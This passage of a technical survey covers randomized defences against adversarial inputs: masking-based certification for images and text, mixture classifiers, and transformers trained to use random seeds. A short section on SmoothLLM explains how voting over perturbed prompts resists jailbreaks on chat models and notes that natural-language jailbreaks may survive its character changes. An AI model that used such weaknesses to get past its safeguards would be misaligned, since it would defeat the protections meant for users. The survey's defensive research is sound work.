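Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert to do the same with small windows. It hides up to four windows at once, to allow for a patch already present and another that might be added. They put real adversarial patches on 500 ImageNet pictures and compared MRCert with PatchCURE. The table shows the results as percentages.

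| Patch size | MRCert: correct | MRCert: correct and certified | PatchCURE: correct | PatchCURE: correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 62.4 | 44.2 | 67.6 | 12.8 |
| 32 pixels | 49.0 | 24.8 | 62.2 | 0.0 |

MRCert loses some accuracy on patched images to obtain its certificates, but hardly any on clean ones, where it scores 81.3% and PatchCURE scores 81.4%. The patch had not changed the undefended model's answer on any of the images that PatchCURE certifies.

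Zhou and colleagues also measured the share of clean images for which both the original and every patched version would get a certificate. For 16-pixel patches, the share is 38.7% with MRCert and 30.5% with VOT-CrossCert, the best voting method in their comparison. For 32-pixel patches, the shares fall to 15.6% and 12.1%. Voting therefore stays close to MRCert on this stricter test, but its clean accuracy is about 10 points lower.

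### Masking words

In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied random masking to text. Their method, RanMASK, hides a fixed share of the words in each copy of the input. It uses BERT or RoBERTa, which are well suited to the task because they were originally trained largely to guess hidden words. The table shows results with RoBERTa on AG News and SST2, a set of short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. "Words covered" is again a median over the test set.

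| Words masked | AG News: clean accuracy (%) | AG News: words covered | SST2: clean accuracy (%) | SST2: words covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7 | 1 | 89.3 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |
| 95% | 85.8 | 5 | – | – |

A classifier can often identify the topic of a news item even under heavy masking, because many of the item's words indicate the topic. Sentiment, however, often depends on a single word. If "love" is the only positive word in a sentence, randomly masking 90% of the words hides it 90% of the time, and the classifier then has to guess.

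Five words are about 11% of a typical news item. A guarantee of that size would easily cover the Word Swap test, which would alter about one word per item. But the guarantee applies to classification, and a model can hardly predict the next word with 90% of the text hidden.

RanMASK's guarantee is also weaker than the one for images. Levine and Feizi assume that the correct class loses a vote for every mask that shows an altered word. Zeng and colleagues point out that the class can only lose votes it had, so they replace $\Delta$ with $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the share of those masks that gave the correct label on the original text. This is valid if $\beta$ refers to the words the attacker changes. However, they estimate $\beta$ by averaging over random choices of words, find that it is close to the overall vote share $p$, and use $p$ instead. But an attacker won't choose words at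 random. In the "love" example, nearly all the masks that show the word give the correct label, so $\beta$ for that word is close to 1 and the true bound is looser than the published one.

For a news item, RanMASK's condition probably allows about one more changed word than the strict condition. If four words of a 40-word text are kept and five are changed, $\Delta$ is 0.43. The strict condition then requires 93% of the votes, and RanMASK's requires 87%. A text with 88% would count as safe against five changed words under RanMASK's condition but only four under the strict one.

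RanMASK also does well in ordinary attack tests. With 90% of the words masked, it raises accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 15.8% to 55.1%, while clean accuracy falls from 93.9% to 91.2%. On SST2, where Zeng and colleagues mask only 30% of the words, accuracy under attack rises less, from 5.4% to 12.9%. It rises to 23.4% if the method favors masking words to which a language model assigns low probability, since these are more often the altered ones. That version lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points.

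Part of the gain on AG News probably comes from making the attack's search harder. When RanMASK averages the classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under TextFooler falls from 55.1% to 42.7%. A vote over 100 copies changes only in steps of 1%, so it often gives the attacker no sign of progress, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that voting can mislead attacks that follow the scores. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found a similar problem in another model trained on randomly masked text. That model looked most robust with one masked copy per answer and became more vulnerable with more copies. The paper concludes that most of the model's robustness came from confusing the attack. The certificate doesn't depend on such confusion, because it holds for the exact vote.

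Hoang and colleagues found that RanMASK loses more clean accuracy than the other defences they tested, and that masking 30% of the words instead of 90% recovers some of it. But the lower rate also removes most of the guarantee.

Newer versions haven't improved the guarantee. On AG News, at a masking rate of 60%, *MaskPure* (2024) covers at most two words with 94.0% clean accuracy, while RanMASK covers two with 95.7%. *RobustMask* (2025) extends the approach from classifiers to search ranking models, where an attacker might change a few words to move a page up the results.

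### Voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM adapts the vote to chat models. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy, and checks whether most of the answers are refusals. It then returns an answer from the majority. Its protection against jailbreaks can be strong, and Hou and colleagues report that it is on a par with ProTransformer's.

The SmoothLLM paper describes the loss in performance on clean prompts as small but not negligible. Some loss is hard to avoid because a vote can settle whether to answer but can't correct the answer. A classifier can combine 100 poor guesses into one reliable label, but a chat model's reply comes from a single altered prompt, so any misunderstanding caused by the changed characters stays in the reply. More copies of the prompt also require more model runs, which matters more for a large chat model than for a small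 classifier.

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that a jailbreak stops working once a certain number of its characters change. Levine and Feizi's certificate needs no such assumption, because it counts the masks that completely hide the altered pixels. SmoothLLM changes a few characters in each copy of the prompt, which leaves most of the attacker's text in place, and a jailbreak written in ordinary language may well survive a few typing errors.

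## When acting at random is the best a transformer can do

Randomised masking uses random draws only to estimate a vote. In some problems, though, choosing at random is itself the best strategy, because an opponent can exploit any fixed choice. Transformers can learn to choose this way if their training rewards good results on the hardest inputs. The theory behind this gives much less support to adding random attention weights by hand.

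### A game with two questions

Suppose a model can store only one of two facts. Fact A is one random bit, and fact B is two. An opponent then asks for one of the facts. If the model hasn't stored it, it guesses correctly 50% of the time for A and 25% for B. The table shows the percent chance that the model answers correctly.

| Strategy | Asked for A | Asked for B | Worst case | Each question half the time |
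|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always store A | 100 | 25 | 25 | 62.5 |
| Always store B | 50 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Store A with probability 0.4, otherwise B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The last strategy is the best defence against a hostile opponent. If the model stores A with probability $p$, it answers A correctly with probability $0.5+0.5p$ and B with probability $1-0.75p$. The first probability rises with $p$ and the second falls, so worst-case accuracy is highest when they are equal, at $p=0.4$.

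The 70% holds against an oblivious adversary, who knows the strategy but has to choose the question before the model makes its random draw. An opponent who could see the draw would always ask for the missing fact, and the model would be right only 40% of the time, less often than if it always stored B. An attacker who averages gradients over a random defence is also an oblivious adversary, because they learn the strategy but not the next draw. Averaging therefore can't remove this kind of advantage.

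Randomness also hurts performance here when the opponent isn't hostile. If the opponent asks each question half the time, always storing B gives 75%, five points more than the random strategy.

### Why ordinary training ignores random bits

In *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) attached random numbers, called a seed, to a transformer's input and let training determine whether the network used them. Training could make the network ignore the seed by setting the relevant weights to zero.

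Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a fixed collection of data, and for that purpose random numbers are useless. If $L(x,r)$ is the loss on input $x$ with seed $r$, then

$$\min_r\,\mathbb{E}_x[L(x,r)]\le\mathbb{E}_{x,r}[L(x,r)],$$

because an average can't be lower than its smallest term. At least one fixed seed does as well as drawing a new one each time. This is half of Yao's minimax principle, a standard result about randomised algorithms. In the experiments, transformers trained on average loss did no better with random bits than without them, and their answers hardly depended on the bits.

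The inequality also applies to the Random Ablation model on the Word Swap test, where the damage doesn't depend on the model. If the weights change on every pass, some fixed set of weights would do at least as well in the same trained network. Contamination is therefore no reason to keep the noise on at inference, unless the model averages several passes per answer. Noise during training could still help.

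### Training for the hardest input

To make randomness worthwhile, von Oswald and colleagues changed the objective to

$$\sqrt[q]{\frac{\bar L_1^{\,q}+\dots+\bar L_n^{\,q}}{n}},\qquad \bar L_i=\frac{L(x_i,r_1)+\dots+L(x_i,r_m)}{m}.$$

The network runs on each of $n$ inputs with $m$ random seeds, and $\bar L_i$ is its average loss on input $i$ over those seeds. With $q=1$, the objective is the ordinary average loss. As $q$ grows, the inputs with the highest loss dominate, and in the limit only the worst one counts.

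In the game, always storing B gives error rates of 0.5 and 0 on the two questions, and the random strategy gives 0.3 on both. For $q=1$, the objective is 0.25 for storing B and 0.30 for the random strategy. For $q=2$, it is 0.35 and 0.30, so the random strategy is better.

The objective averages over seeds before applying the power $q$, so an input that fails on half the seeds adds much less to the objective than one that always fails. With a single seed per input, this advantage disappears, and there is no incentive to act at random.

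Von Oswald and colleagues also prove that a random model has a strictly lower worst-case loss than any deterministic one if the set of inputs is closed and bounded, the loss is continuous, and two further conditions hold. Several seeds must each give the best worst-case loss possible for a deterministic model, and no single input may be the worst for all of them. A network large enough to solve every input perfectly can't meet the last condition. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the game, the two fixed strategies have different worst cases, and mixing them still helps.

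They tested the objective on three tasks with small transformers, each with two layers.

| Task | What makes it hard | Random input | $q$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one of up to 20 five-bit values | The memory is too small for the whole list | Ten bits | 100 | 30 |
| Colour a ring of ten points with three colours, so that neighbours differ | Each point can attend only to its neighbours | One number from 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 |
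| Find a treasure on a 5-by-5 grid | The location is unknown | A vector of normal noise | Worst location only | 10 |

In the recall task, the network uses attention without the softmax, which squeezes everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. After ordinary training, a given input succeeds either with almost every seed or with almost none. Randomness appears at about $q=16$, and at $q=32$ every input has some chance of success. On long lists, the deterministic model's success on hard inputs falls to zero. The random model keeps a moderate success rate there, and a majority vote over many seeds recalls nearly every value. ("Hard" mostly means the 95th percentile of difficulty, which is milder than the true worst case.)

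A vote works so well because the correct answers agree and the wrong ones scatter. If a run has stored the requested value 25% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the 32 possible values, the correct value gets 27% of the votes and each wrong one about 2%. In general, if the correct answer leads every wrong one by at least $\Delta$ and there are $K$ wrong answers, the vote is right with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

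$$\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}$$

runs. (The paper prints the fraction in the logarithm upside down.) In this example, 258 runs guarantee 99%.

However, those runs have 258 memories between them. The vote succeeds because the runs fail on different inputs. It doesn't show that one small memory can hold more, and a vote over so many draws is almost deterministic. A fairer control, which von Oswald and colleagues don't include, would be a group of deterministic networks trained to store different parts of the list.

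In the colouring task, the random model has a clear advantage on hard inputs once $q$ exceeds 3, and voting brings its success close to 100%. Sampling each colour from a deterministic network's output probabilities works less well. One likely reason is that colours sampled separately can clash. If the colour of every point were chosen uniformly at random, only 1.7% of rings would be valid. A network that receives random numbers as input can coordinate the colours.

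On the grid, any fixed search route reaches some cell last. The random agent varies its route, so it does much better when the treasure is in the worst location, and it earns nearly the same average reward as an agent trained to maximize average reward. But the deterministic agent with the worst-case objective failed to train properly, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of randomness from the benefit of the objective.

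The opponent in these tasks chooses the hardest legitimate input and never corrupts one. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that their method could also protect against altered inputs, but don't test this. Using $m$ seeds also multiplies memory use and running time by about $m$.

### How far noise can limit an attack

Noise can also protect a model by masking small changes an attacker makes to an input. If the noise is large compared with the change, the model's answers to the original and altered inputs have nearly the same distribution. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) bounds the difference between these distributions for a family of noise that includes Gaussian and Laplace. The defender can add the noise at any layer. The bound depends on how far the attacker can move the signal at that layer, but not on the layers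 after it, because further processing can't make two noisy signals easier to tell apart.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, give a simpler version for Gaussian noise on the input. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker can move the image by a Euclidean distance of at most $\alpha$, accuracy falls by at most

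$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and pixel values from −1 to 1, this is 8 points for a distance of 0.1 and 38 points for 0.5. But changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 of the brightness range moves it by about 3.5. The bound then allows a loss of more than 99.9 points, so it guarantees nothing against the standard attack.

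In the 2019 experiments, noise of this strength lowered a convolutional network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.8% to 82.4%. It raised accuracy under PGD from 38.4% to 58.7%, with gradients averaged over 80 draws. The attack seems to have been weak, since the undefended network still reached 38.4%. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) report 0% for an undefended network in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, with almost the same budget and 100 steps instead of 20.

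Random attention weights don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because they multiply the signal instead of adding noise of a fixed size to it. If every token has the same value $v$, the head outputs $v$ whatever the weights are, so an attacker who shifts all the values equally faces no noise. AdvFooler fits the theorem better, since it adds Gaussian noise to the hidden states. But changing one word can move a hidden state a long way, and the bound may then guarantee very little.

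### When a mixture beats a fixed classifier

A random classifier can also be a mixture, which picks one of several deterministic classifiers at random for each answer. Pinot and colleagues proved in the 2020 paper that a mixture of two can beat any deterministic classifier. The theorem covers two-class problems with a deterministic attacker who incurs a penalty $\lambda$ for every input they change. The second classifier in the mixture is the best response to the attacker's best attack on the first.

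Suppose the attacker's penalty for altering an image is $\lambda = 0.3$ and the mixture uses the first classifier 80% of the time. A change that fools only the second classifier works 20% of the time, too rarely to justify the penalty. A change that fools only the first is still worthwhile, but the attacker's net gain falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The theorem requires the first classifier's share to exceed both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so as the penalty approaches zero, that share approaches 100% and the second classifier disappears from the mixture. The result therefore matters less for an attacker who has a copy of the model and can alter images with almost no penalty.

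Pinot and colleagues also built such a mixture, with 80% weight on an adversarially trained classifier and 20% on a second one trained on images that fool the first. On CIFAR-10, they report 55% accuracy under an averaging PGD attack, up from 42% for adversarial training alone, while clean accuracy falls from 83% to 80%. The 55% is too high. If the attacker targets only the first classifier, it is right 42% of the time, so even if the second were always right, the mixture would score $0.8\times42+0.2\times100=53.6\%$. This assumes that the first classifier is as robust as the one in the comparison, which had the same kind of training. The averaging attack was apparently weaker than an attack on the first classifier alone.

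*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) points out that later work also found such mixtures less robust than their creators had claimed. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* calls for better ways to train them.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when a mixture helps against an attacker who pays no price. The attacker knows everything except the random draw, and each answer comes from one draw. For each image, they compare the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool one at a time with the largest share that a single change can fool together. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a coin game in which any predictable player loses. If risk means the error rate under the best attack, then

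$$\text{risk of the mixture}=\text{average risk of its members}-\text{average gap}.$$

For example, suppose two classifiers each have a risk of 40%, and on 10% of images the attacker can fool either one, but not both with the same change. A mixture that uses each half the time has a gap of 0.5 on those images, which lowers its risk to 35%. If the second classifier had a risk of 60%, the mixture's risk would be 45%, and the defender would do better to use the first alone. A mixture helps only if the average gap exceeds the difference between its members' average risk and the risk of the best deterministic classifier available.

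With only two classes, a deterministic classifier can always match the mixture by computing the probability that the random classifier outputs "class 1" and choosing that class if the probability exceeds a threshold. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the random classifier's risk is at least as high as the average risk over all thresholds, so some threshold does at least as well. This doesn't contradict the 2020 theorem, because here the attacker is not penalized. The deterministic classifier may be more complex than any member of the mixture. In one of their examples, no straight-line classifier gets below a risk of 1/3, while a mixture of two reaches 1/4. A deterministic rule that combines the two lines can do at least as well as the mixture.

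The choice of rule matters. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example in which averaging two classifiers' scores makes a classifier that is easier to attack than either one, whereas a random mixture is never less robust than its least robust member. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows another way to remove the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input. The defender fixes a set of random draws in advance and uses them for every answer. With enough draws, the resulting classifier is very likely to be about as robust as the random one.

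With three classes, randomness can be necessary to get the lowest risk. Suppose there are three images, one from each class, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same blurred image, which gives three blurred images in total. A deterministic classifier has to give each blurred image one label. An original image is safe only if both of its blurred versions get its label, so at most one of the three can be safe, and the risk is at least 2/3. A random classifier can choose evenly between the two possible labels for each blurred image. The attacker then succeeds half the time on every original, so the risk is 1/2.

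*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several datasets where randomness substantially lowers the best possible risk, and identifies three conditions that data must meet before randomness can help at all. The two-class theorem doesn't cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes or a language model's vocabulary, but that alone doesn't mean random attention helps with them.

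### Random attention weights as a mixture

If the weights change on every pass, each draw turns the network into a different deterministic classifier, so the formula for the matching penny gap applies to the Random Ablation model on images. Randomness then helps only if different draws have different weaknesses. Ordinary training doesn't reward such differences, and learning to tolerate the noise makes the network's answers more alike across draws. Von Oswald's transformers could ignore their random bits, but the Random Ablation model can at most compensate for its random weights.

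The noisy transformer that Popovic and colleagues tested is consistent with this. Strong noise lowered accuracy under their averaging attack, so any benefit from different weaknesses was too small to make up for other losses.

To measure the gap, someone could draw 20 sets of attention weights, attack each resulting network separately, and then search for a single change to each image that fools as many of the 20 networks as possible. That last search has to be thorough, because a weak search would make the gap look larger than it is. If the gap is zero, at least one of the 20 sets, used every time, is as robust as picking among them at random.
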